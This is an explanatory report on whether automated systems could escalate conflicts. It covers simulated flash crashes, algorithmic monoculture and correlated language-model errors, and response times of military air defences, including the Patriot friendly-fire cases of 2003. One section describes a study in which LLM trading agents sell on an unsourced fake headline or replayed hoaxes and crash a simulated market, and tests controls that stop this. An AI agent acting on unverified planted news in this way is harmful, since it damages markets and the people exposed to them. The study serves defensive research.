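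Each step lasts one second. The team fitted the model to the exchange rate between sterling and the dollar in the first week of October 2016. In 53 per cent of the runs, all eight statistics they checked fell within the range that the real data allowed. With the fitted settings, a market maker had a 28 per cent chance of acting in any given second, the fundamental trader 15 per cent and the momentum trader three per cent. Prices were stable because the fundamental trader usually acted before the momentum trader could do much harm.

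Kårvik and colleagues then let the momentum trader and one of the market makers act more often. In one run, a big random sale pushed the price down. The fast market maker cut its price and withdrew offers. The momentum trader sold because the price was falling, which lowered the price again and made the fast market maker withdraw more offers. The slow market maker bought most of what the momentum trader sold. The price stopped falling when the fundamental trader finally acted.

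The team sped up the two fast traders separately to test which was responsible. Large episodes, with price moves of at least five standard deviations, occurred only when both were fast. When only the momentum trader was fast, it sold into a market that still had offers, and when only the market maker was fast, it withdrew but no one exploited the gap. Of the four models, this one is closest to what writers on flash war have in mind, since each program's reaction sets off the other's. But here too, traders who act more often also trade more, so the effect is not purely due to speed.

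Kårvik and colleagues conclude that a large order is not enough to cause a flash episode, but a 2013 model by Brewer and co-authors produced one with an extremely large order alone. The real mini flash crashes of 2007 and 2008 are also hard to reconcile with Kårvik's model, because Braun's team found that one order often moved the price far enough by itself. Whether a large order is enough probably depends on how much the order book holds when the order arrives, which each modeller sets differently.

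Gao and colleagues easily produced small crashes after they cut the number of market makers from 20 to five and added two "spiking traders", who occasionally send several orders in the same direction. In their example, the price fell almost 0.8 per cent in nine seconds and then recovered, which is far too slow to count as an ultrafast extreme event. Higher inventory limits made such crashes rarer, but the fundamental traders' speed made no visible difference because the crashes were over before these traders took much part.

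### Crashes that start by chance

*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market that crashes without a large seller or market makers who dump their holdings. The model has 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones, who trade in 1,200 one-minute sessions. A slow trader acts every 10 to 40 minutes and switches between following trends and buying below value, depending on which has been more profitable. The fast traders see the slow traders' orders before they send their own.

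A fast trader trades only if the last price change exceeded its threshold, which is between zero and 20 per cent. It buys or sells with equal odds, placing its order just beyond the best available price and adjusting the size to the quantity on offer. These orders use up the best offers on both sides of the order book, which widens the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

Over 50 runs, the model averaged 8.8 flash crashes per run, defined as price falls of at least five per cent that reversed within 30 minutes. Without the fast traders, there were no crashes, and prices varied only a quarter as much. During crashes, nearly all the fast traders were selling and nearly all the slow traders were buying.

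Traders who choose at random are more likely to all sell at once when few of them are active. After a price change of one per cent, about five of the 100 fast traders take part, and the chance that all five sell is 1 in 32. After a change of five per cent, about 25 take part, and the chance that they all sell falls to about 1 in 33 million. The larger group that trades during a crash is therefore almost certain to be balanced between buyers and sellers, which is one of the reasons the price recovers.

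The fast traders in this model do not imitate each other or react to each other's selling. Their selling looks coordinated only because a handful of programs happen to sell at the same time. The result also depends on the model's use of the highest price paid in a session as the closing price, which means that low-priced trades count as a crash only if hardly anyone paid more in the same minute. The crashes are also far too common. Since 1,200 minutes is about three American trading days, this market crashes roughly three times a day.

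Jacob Leal and colleagues got their model's most useful result by varying how long a fast trader's unfilled order stayed in the order book before it was cancelled. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Unfilled orders stay for | Crashes per run | Average length | Total time in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.8 | 14.1 minutes | about 124 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 3.1 | 17.4 minutes | about 54 minutes |
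| 10 minutes | 2.1 | 20.1 minutes | about 43 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 1.7 | 19.0 minutes | about 32 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 1.0 | 24.0 minutes | about 24 minutes |

Quick cancellation makes crashes more frequent because it is accompanied by more aggressive use of the slow traders' offers. It also makes them shorter, because no old orders remain near the bottom of the crash to hold the price down. Jacob Leal and colleagues call the overall effect ambiguous and warn regulators against simply charging for cancellations. But by their figures, the market with the quickest cancellations spends about five times as long in crashes as the one with the slowest. In this model, a regulator who wanted to minimize total disruption would therefore favor slower cancellation, though that may not be the right choice in a real market.

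### How a crash reaches other assets

Each of these simulations contains one asset. Paulin and colleagues linked up to 195 of them by adding investment funds that hold several assets and have borrowed money to buy them.

A fund might have $1 million of its own and $4 million borrowed from a bank, all invested in shares. If the shares lose five per cent, the fund has $4.75 million in shares and only $750,000 of its own, so its debt has risen from 4 times its own money to 5.3 times. That is an increase of a third, and in the model the bank tolerates at most 20 per cent. The bank orders the fund to return to a ratio of 4, which means selling $1 million of shares, about a fifth of what it owns. The fund sells some of everything, including assets that were not in trouble. The sales push down the prices of those assets, and other funds that hold them may then have to sell as well.

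In the simulations, more overlap between the funds' holdings sometimes made the whole system more stable, which surprised the researchers. When holdings overlapped heavily, the speed at which a crash spread did not rise or fall steadily as each fund divided its money among more assets. The researchers also looked at how much time regulators would have while a crash was spreading, and concluded that precautions taken beforehand may work better than a reaction once it has started.

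In this model, a crash spreads from one asset to the next through banks and loans, so the spread is less relevant to a clash between two armed forces than the behaviour within a single market. The model also leaves out some real links between markets. For example, its funds cannot bet on falling prices, and none of its assets track each other's prices as the E-mini and SPY do.

### Several explanations for the same crash

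Only two of the four models start with a large seller, and their fast traders behave very differently.

| Model | What starts the fall | What fast traders do | What ends the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | One large seller | Buy until full, then sell and leave | Fundamental traders buy at low prices |
| Paulin and colleagues | One large seller | Trade on imbalances, within small limits | The seller finishes and fundamental traders buy |
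| Kårvik and colleagues | A random large order | One withdraws offers, another sells | The fundamental trader acts |
| Jacob Leal and colleagues | Chance | Happen to sell at the same time | More fast traders arrive on both sides |

All of the simulated markets produce a steep fall and a quick recovery, so a realistic price curve is poor evidence that the rules behind it are right. Gao's model matches the real curve most closely, but its reported settings are inconsistent. The team acknowledges adjusting the seller, the makers' inventory limit and the fundamental traders' speed to get a realistic crash, and says it kept everything else as fitted to that morning's trading. Yet all seven fitted settings listed for the crash run differ from the values reported for that morning. The level of noise trading, for instance, is 0.34 in one list and 0.01 in the other. This may be a mistake in the write-up,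 but it leaves unclear how much the team adjusted.

The simulated recovery is also less impressive than it looks. The fundamental traders need an estimate of what a contract is worth, and Gao and colleagues got one by smoothing the real prices from that day. The simulated buyers were therefore aiming at a price based partly on the real recovery.

Gao's model does not match the accounts from 2010, which are a stricter test. Gao and colleagues say that their market makers correspond to real high-frequency traders, but one simulated maker can hold 7,000 contracts, while all 16 of the real traders together never held more than about 4,000. The simulated crash happens because fast traders build up a huge stock and then dump it. The real ones sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the low, which may have mattered a good deal in an almost empty order book but was not the kind of sell-off that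 causes the simulated crash.

Paulin's fast traders have more realistic limits, but the seller is more aggressive than the real one. The fund's nine per cent applied to all its sales in a minute, whereas in the model each order can be that large. The seller sends an order every ten seconds on average, so its sales in a minute can reach 54 per cent. The team could not find out how often the fund had placed orders, and chose ten seconds based on their own crash results. Even so, the price in their example took about 33 minutes of selling to collapse, compared with 13 in reality.

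In all four models, offers to buy become scarce or the gap between bids and asks widens before or during the steepest part of the fall. In three of them, the fall ends when traders who care about value start buying heavily, and in two of those, the crashes shrink or disappear when these traders are closer in speed to the fast ones. Only Gao's model shows a peak in the effect of inventory limits, only Jacob Leal's shows a trade-off between frequent and long crashes, and only the Bank of England's shows a need for two kinds of fast trader.

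Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experiments. Gao and colleagues based part of their model on the Bank model, Kårvik and colleagues drew on the work of Jacob Leal's team, and all four groups knew the official report on the 2010 crash. A modeller who includes slow buyers because the report mentions them will naturally find that slow buyers matter.

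The traders in these models also cannot learn. Kårvik and colleagues warn that real traders might change their behaviour in response to a new rule, which would make the model a poor guide to the rule's effects. The spiking traders and the distressed seller cause a crash only as a by-product of their trading, whereas an enemy might look for the point at which the other side's capacity runs out and apply pressure there.

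Market modellers could fit their settings to a complete order book and check their results against findings from individual accounts, but they still could not settle which rules caused the crash. Someone modelling opposing air defences would have no such records of a battle between two automated forces. Simulation could show that certain rules lead to escalation, but the market examples give little reason to trust its estimates of how likely that is.

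## What happens when many systems share one model or strategy?

In the market that Jacob Leal's team simulated, fast traders each choose at random whether to sell, so five of them all sell together 1 time in 32. Five copies of one program would always make the same choice, so they would all sell together half the time.

The same arithmetic applies to failures. The table compares ten independently failing systems with ten copies of one system. In both cases, each system fails one per cent of the time.

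| | Ten independent systems | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least two fail | 0.4% | 1% |
| All ten fail | 1 time in 100 billion billion | 1% |

Ten copies of one system have the same average number of failures as ten independent systems, but the copies all fail at once. Copies are therefore safer if a single failure is already a disaster, and more dangerous if working systems can cover for a broken one. Partial overlap is nearly as bad as full overlap. If each system fails 1 per cent of the time and half of those failures come from a fault common to all ten, all ten fail together about 0.5 per cent of the time.

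In a monoculture, many actors rely on the same model, data or strategy, so they tend to fail together. Programs that different firms wrote separately can end up using the same strategy. Each program may work perfectly, but they hold the same positions, so one firm's selling hurts the others. Programs that share a model make the same mistakes even if they never affect each other. Programs that share data can all go wrong if the data are false, even if their models differ.

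### The crowded funds of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suddenly lost large sums. They used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, which should have protected them from movements in the overall market. The funds were already losing heavily on 7 and 8 August, when the market barely moved. Press reports the following week put their losses for the month at between 5 and 30 per cent.

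Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same type on more than 3,600 American shares. Each day, the strategy bought shares that had done worse than average the day before, and borrowed and sold ("sold short") those that had done better. It lost 6.85 per cent from 7 to 9 August and gained 5.92 per cent on 10 August. In the previous year, its daily returns had a standard deviation of only 0.52 per cent. Real funds multiplied such losses by borrowing. A fund with $25 of its own money behind $100 of purchases and $100 of short sales would have lost about 27 per cent of its money from 7 to 9 August.

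Khandani and Lo suspect that a large fund had to sell its portfolio in a hurry, perhaps because of losses on mortgage investments. The sales moved prices against all funds with similar holdings, most of which had built their portfolios by similar methods. Some cut their positions to limit the damage, which moved prices further. They then missed part of the recovery on 10 August.

The crowding had built up over years. Before trading costs, the test strategy earned an average of 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 and 0.13 per cent in 2007. As competition reduced profits, funds borrowed more to keep up their returns, which left them less able to hold their positions through a loss. The same strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was nearing collapse.

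In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and concluded that the selling had begun in July. They also inferred that market makers began withdrawing money on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers for what the funds were selling. They call these explanations speculative because all their evidence is indirect. In 2007 they had written that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those directly involved may not have seen the wider picture.

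The spiral took days, and the stock market closed every night. Crowding can evidently do its damage without machine speed.

In *Liquidity Withdrawal and the 'Flash Crash' on May 6, 2010*, Lee, Cheng and Koh likewise blame crowding for the crash. They built a large simulation around five hypotheses from the regulators' preliminary report, and its prices had roughly the same statistical properties as real E-mini prices between 2:30 and 3:00 that afternoon. They think the crash owed less to high-frequency trading itself than to the dominance of strategies that reacted alike to the same variables, which left few traders to take the other side. They also blame rules that changed how trading worked mid-session.

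This resembles Johnson's idea of crowds of algorithms. As with the other simulations, realistic prices are only weak support for the theory. The account records from 2010 fit it only partly, because the fast traders often traded with one another instead of all selling at once.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Sharing a model can do harm even when the model is good. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers who all use the same algorithm to rank applicants can make worse hires overall than if each had used its own, less accurate method.

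An invented example shows how. Two firms each want to hire one person, and only one applicant is excellent. Each firm has its own test, which identifies her 55 per cent of the time, independently of any other test. An algorithm available to both firms identifies her 75 per cent of the time. A coin toss decides which firm picks first, and a firm that fails to identify her hires someone else.

| Your firm uses | The other firm uses | You hire her | One of you hires her |
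|---|---|---|---|
| Own test | Own test | 39.9% | 79.8% |
| Algorithm | Own test | 54.4% | 88.8% |
| Own test | Algorithm | 34.4% | 88.8% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 37.5% | 75.0% |

Suppose two firms are hiring from the same pool of applicants, and each can buy the same screening algorithm. Each firm gains by buying it whether or not the other does, so both buy it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. If the algorithm overlooks an applicant for the firm that picks first, it overlooks her again for the second firm, whereas a separate test would have given her another chance.

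The loss in this example is only about five percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that this may be typical. It proves a limit on how much welfare a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. But that limit is of little use for judging a market crash, because in August 2007 each fund's sales added to the other funds' losses, while a bad hire at one firm does not make the other firm's hire worse.

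Buying different models only helps if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected from random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

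The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat. Wrong answers in an exam are often tempting, so people who get a question wrong probably tend to choose the same answer too. The overlap between models' errors is also far from complete. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, but they all chose the same wrong answer on only one of them.

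Even so, the overlap can make a second opinion nearly worthless. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent on a test of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others outvoted it too often.

Kim and colleagues also had language models rank real CVs for 20 simulated firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of these rejections are reasonable, since any competent judge would reject a weak applicant, but the result also shows that 20 separate decisions can add little to a single decision.

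### Four hundred agents and a fake headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how such similarity could affect a market. It studied trading agents, programs in which a language model decides what to buy and sell. Of the 15 academic designs it reviewed, 12 used models from the GPT-4 family and 14 took news as input.

The first step was to measure how three newer models trade: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 descriptions of a situation, each repeated three times, and had to buy, sell or hold. The agent always owned 300 shares, either just bought or already down three per cent. The descriptions combined these two positions with three companies and nine recent price changes, from a six per cent fall to a six per cent rise. Half of them included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's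 accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. Nearly all of these orders were to sell the whole position. Without the report, the models behaved differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money. Gemini sometimes did the same, but often bought after a fall if its position was new.

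Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold in response to one of them, while Luna nearly always held on two others and usually replied that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28 per cent of cases when one hoax used Barack Obama's name, as the original had, but in 96 per cent when it used "the President" instead. The model had apparently learned about the real incident in training, but that knowledge would not protect it against a new hoax.

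The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100 a share, for an hour in one-second steps. Value traders, who represent fundamental traders, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Steady selling of *S* shares a second therefore lowers the price by about *S*/80 dollars. A program that sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes sells 200 a second, which should lower the price by about $2.50, or 2.5 per cent. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6 per cent.

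Each agent decides once every four minutes, about as long as a popular published design takes, and buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall of at least five per cent as a crash. After the fake report, the market crashed in 2 per cent of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30 per cent with 150 and 92 per cent with 200. With 300 or more agents, it crashed in every run for all three models.

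The formula explains only part of this. If 200 agents sell their shares over four minutes and a few miss the news, they sell about 233 shares a second, which is enough to lower the price by $2.90. The rest probably comes from bunching, because each agent sells all 300 shares in one order and several orders can arrive close together. Each share sold also moves the price up to five times as much once the market has become volatile. When each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes, but 400 still did.

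The headline crash happened because the agents all reacted to the same report, not because they reacted to each other in a spiral. Luna agents never sold because of a falling price, but they crashed the market about as often as the others.

A real feedback loop appeared when a large sale from outside started the fall. The price dropped by 9.2 per cent without agents and by 17.3 per cent with 400 DeepSeek agents, which sold because the price was falling and so lowered it further. When the agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the drop reached 35.9 per cent. Gemini agents made the crash only a little worse, and Luna agents had no effect.

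Using different models protects a market only against things the models react to differently. Mixing the three models equally reduced the 17.3 per cent to 12.8 per cent, because a third of the agents then ignored the price. After the headline, the mixture barely helped, and 200 mixed agents crashed the market in 92 per cent of runs, as often as 200 DeepSeek agents did.

### Which controls worked

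Wang and Saxena then added three controls. A freeze blocks agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the language model. A hard limit caps each agent's holding at 300 shares and bars it from trading once it has lost three per cent. A source check lets agents act on news only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

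| Control | Fake headline | 120,000 shares sold in ten minutes | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, for comparison | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The source check removed the headline's effect only because no second source repeated the headline. When the check failed for half of the agents, 88 per cent of runs crashed. The freeze worked against all three shocks but also caused some false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

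The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs. The pause starts when the price moves too far from its average over the past five minutes, but the agents' orders arrived slowly enough for the average to fall too.

A small change to the hard limit had the worst result. When agents that had lost three per cent sold everything instead of stopping, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, and those agents' sales pushed still more past theirs. Selling everything is a sensible way for one investor to limit a loss, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of others follow the same rule.

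The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the market's depth. A $12 million sale moves the simulated price by 2.6 per cent, so the market resembles that for a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were needed to cause a crash reliably, instead of 300. Crashes are also more likely because all the agents decide within the same four minutes. When each agent had its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of headline runs, though 600 still did so in 97 per cent.

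Wang and Saxena tested one shortcut, which was to draw Luna's decisions from the table of measured probabilities. They instead had Luna decide live after the headline, using the simulated prices. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the table. The mechanism seems solid within the simulation, but the thresholds are not estimates for any real market.

### Shared software in one force

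If an army installs the same target-recognition software in every air-defence battery, a single fault could make all the batteries misjudge the same aircraft. The fault could be a gap in the training data, a bad update or a wrong entry in the threat library (the database that the software uses to identify radars and missiles). Checking with a neighbouring battery wouldn't catch the error, because its software would make the same one. Two independent systems with a one per cent error rate would both be wrong 1 time in 10,000, but two copies of the same system would both be wrong 1 time in 100. Adding a second radar that feeds the same software doesn't help much, because it only protects against errors in the first radar's signal.

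As in the hiring example, choosing the most accurate software for each battery can leave the whole force worse off. But unlike competing firms, an army can have one buyer decide for everyone and deliberately mix suppliers. The mixture still has to be tested, because Kim and colleagues' results suggest that two products with different names may fail on the same targets, especially if both are very accurate.

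This argument rests on civilian evidence. Kim and colleagues studied exam questions and job applications, and Wang and Saxena studied trading. Neither team measured whether two military systems make the same errors, and software trained on radar signals may behave quite differently from a language model. The size of the risk also depends on which military programmes of 2025 and 2026 share commercial models, suppliers or threat libraries. Only procurement records and test results could establish that.

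### Similar software on opposite sides

Similarity matters less often between enemy systems than between trading systems. Sellers that use the same strategy push one price in the same direction, but two hostile forces don't act on a common price. If both sides' systems assess a situation correctly, it makes no difference that they use the same model.

Sharing a model matters if both sides' systems misread the same event. Suppose a solar storm disables satellites on both sides, and each side's system has a one per cent chance of wrongly reporting an enemy attack. Independent systems both raise the alarm in 1 storm in 10,000, while copies with the same data both do so in 1 in 100. When both do, each side sees the other getting ready to fight, which seems to confirm the alarm. But the chance that at least one side raises a false alarm is about two per cent with independent systems and one per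 cent with copies. If a mistake by one side is enough to start the fighting, copies are safer. They are more dangerous only if a side that knows there was no attack could calm the other down.

The remaining possibility is that each side's response triggers the other's, which can happen even when the systems differ. The two booksellers' programs, for example, followed different rules. Whether the exchange grows depends on the loop gain. If two copies of a system answer every attack with one ten per cent larger, the gain is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the exchange grows. If they answer with one ten per cent smaller, the gain is 0.81 and it dies out. Replacing one of the aggressive copies with a restrained one gives 0.99, barely enough to stop the growth. Replacing both stops it quickly, even though the two sides are then identical again.

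## Which military systems act too fast for people to intervene?

For two automated forces to answer each other's attacks, round after round, three conditions have to hold:

1. Each response is automatic.
2. It finishes before a person can stop it.
3. Its effect reaches an opposing automatic system, which responds in turn.

The programs in the 2010 crash came close to meeting all three conditions, because the fund's program and the fast traders' programs reacted automatically to each other's trades. Someone at the fund could presumably have switched its program off during those 13 minutes, but nobody could have followed the individual trades. A car's airbag inflates automatically and before the driver can react, but no other machine responds to it.

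An operator may be able to stop an automated response in about a second, but deciding whether to stop it takes longer. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that people who think for less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts. He cites a century of psychological research but names no studies, so a minute is only a rough guide. Many defences give their crews between a second and a minute, which may be enough time to stop a shot but is hardly enough to work out whether they should.

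The table's times for Aegis and Patriot come from accounts of combat. The others are rough estimates based on speeds and distances or on how such equipment generally works.

| System | Typical response time | Automatic? | Too fast to stop? | Sets off an opposing automatic system? | Status in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx guns on warships | About 6 seconds | Yes | Yes | No | In service |
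| Aegis missile defence on warships | Under a minute | A person usually approves | Little time to judge | No | In service |
| Patriot against ballistic missiles | 10 seconds to 2 minutes | In automatic mode | Often | Rarely | In heavy combat use |
| Vehicle protection | Under a second | Yes | Yes | No | In service |
| Radar-hunting drones | Seconds, once they find a target | Yes | Mostly | Yes, automatic air defences | In service |
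| Adaptive jamming | Thousandths of a second | Yes | Yes | Yes, adaptive radios and radars | Details mostly secret |
| Blocking a cyber-attack | Seconds or less | Yes | Often | Only if the attacking program adapts | In everyday use |
| Automatic cyber counter-attack | Seconds or more | Yes | Probably | Yes | Known mainly from scenarios |
| Interceptor drones | Minutes, then a few seconds of final approach | Partly | Only at the end | No | In service in Ukraine |
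| AI-flown fighters | Fractions of a second | Yes | Yes | Yes, if both sides use them | Trials |
| Military satellite manoeuvres | Usually hours | Mostly not | No | No | In service |
| Target-selection software | Seconds to hours, including approval | No | No | No | In service |

### Defences that hit only what is coming at them

On 30 January 2024, a Houthi anti-ship missile got within a nautical mile of the American destroyer Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx shot it down, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The Phalanx is a computer-controlled, radar-guided gun that can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute. American officials described the target as a cruise missile, according to Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. If it was flying at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound,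 it was about six seconds from the ship. A sailor might have time to switch the gun off but not to investigate the target, so people make the real decision earlier, when they switch the gun on.

Vehicle protection systems have even less time. Israel's Trophy, which Israeli and some American tanks carry, uses radar to detect incoming rockets and fires at them. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres a second arrives in half a second. The system has to detect the grenade, work out whether it will hit, and shoot within that time.

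Phalanx and Trophy fire automatically, too fast for a person to stop them, but they destroy a missile or grenade that the enemy has already fired, and the launcher doesn't react. In a market, trading programs can set each other off because every sale can change a price that they all use. An interception would set off an enemy system in the same way only if that system detected the interception and automatically fired again.

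People usually remain involved on warships with the Aegis combat system. Between 10 and 20 sailors at a time track aircraft, missiles and ships from a room full of screens and approve the orders to fire, according to *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025). According to a sponsored article in Breaking Defense, the crew of the destroyer Carney had less than a minute to spot ballistic missiles, identify them and decide what to do. Companies that sell faster software have a reason to emphasize how little time crews have, but the figure is plausible for such fast missiles.

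Drones give crews more time to respond but are harder to identify. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that the radar or the crew can mistake a friendly jet for a drone on a similar course, or the reverse. The captain also worried that sailors who keep dismissing false radar tracks might one day dismiss a missile. In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during a long Houthi attack, even though the Navy has people check targets before firing. Investigators had not yet explained the mistake when Ziezulewicz wrote.

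### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

The best-documented failures of a fast automated defence involve Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot when it is in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile shield of the early 1970s. Once someone gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer largely ran the battle against nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are many more aircraft that could be mistaken for missiles. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked with the system since the late 1970s, recalls that the army originally advised against using the automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat against Iraqi Scud missiles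 in 1991, because ballistic missiles left too little time for direct control, and the army came to rely on it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 60 American and allied Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

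The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Several things had gone wrong, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004):

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending jet fitted them.
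- The Tornado did not answer the coded radio signal that separates friends from enemies, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The Patriot crew had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit.

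The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched a missile. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures.

Commanders then tried to add a human check before firing. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could track targets without firing. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley explains that as the interceptor neared the missile's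 expected position, its own seeker detected an American F/A-18 there, and the interceptor destroyed it.

The two shootdowns had different causes. In the first, the computer made a mistake and people acted on it. In the second, the system fired by itself after an officer unknowingly removed the last barrier to firing. An army board thought the officer should still have stopped the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight. If the board was right, the officer had enough time to intervene but lacked understanding. No opposing machine took part in either shootdown, so they show what a fast chain of events on one side can do but are not evidence of a spiral between opposing systems.

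Patriot's error rate is much higher when measured per engagement than per friendly flight. Two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were friendly fire, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. With that many friendly flights, a defence system can kill people even if it is almost always right.

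More human control also had a drawback. An army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended manual operation and urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", which probably meant batteries working without a link to headquarters. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, according to Hawley. By then Iraq had no ballistic missiles left to fire at the coalition. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

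### How crews use Patriot now

In Hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile*, a Ukrainian Patriot operator named Dmytro says he has about ten seconds per missile and "maybe one second to think." This fits the time needed to prepare a missile to fire, which is just under nine seconds according to Herrera and Foltynova's *How the Patriot Air Defense System Works*. Recent upgrades detect ballistic missiles earlier, giving crews slightly longer. American crews who defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 expected to have about two minutes, according to General Caine in The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History*.

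Ukrainian Patriot crews apparently choose automatic or manual mode depending on the target. They have switched to manual to avoid wasting interceptors on cheap drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rewrote the Patriot playbook* (2026). A Ukrainian air force spokesman said in Euromaidan Press' *Patriot air defenses struggle to track Russia’s modified missiles* that Patriot works automatically against ballistic missiles and struggles to predict the path of those that weave on approach. By early July 2026, Ukraine had shot down 164 of the 521 ballistic missiles Russia had launched that year, less than a third.

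The war with Iran has added many more engagements. Aviation Week's *US Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reports that the American command responsible for air defence in the Middle East shot down over 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months. On 28 February 2026 alone, the United Arab Emirates reported intercepting 132 of 137 ballistic missiles and 195 of 209 drones (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). These are the militaries' own figures, and they do not include how many shots a person approved.

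A pilot's mistake, rather than automation, may have caused the loss of three American F-15s to friendly fire in Kuwait in March 2026. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which sounds like a repeat of 2003. But people familiar with the case suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

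### When the response reaches another machine

A third friendly-fire incident in 2003 came closer to a feedback loop than the two shootdowns did. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes. The pilot probably knew that a ground radar was tracking the plane, but not whose radar it was.

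In separate incidents in 2003, the F-16 pilot responded to a Patriot radar, and the crew that shot down the Tornado responded to what they thought was a radar-seeking missile. People made both decisions, and everyone involved was on the same side. Together these reactions make a loop in which each side's defence looks like an attack to the other.

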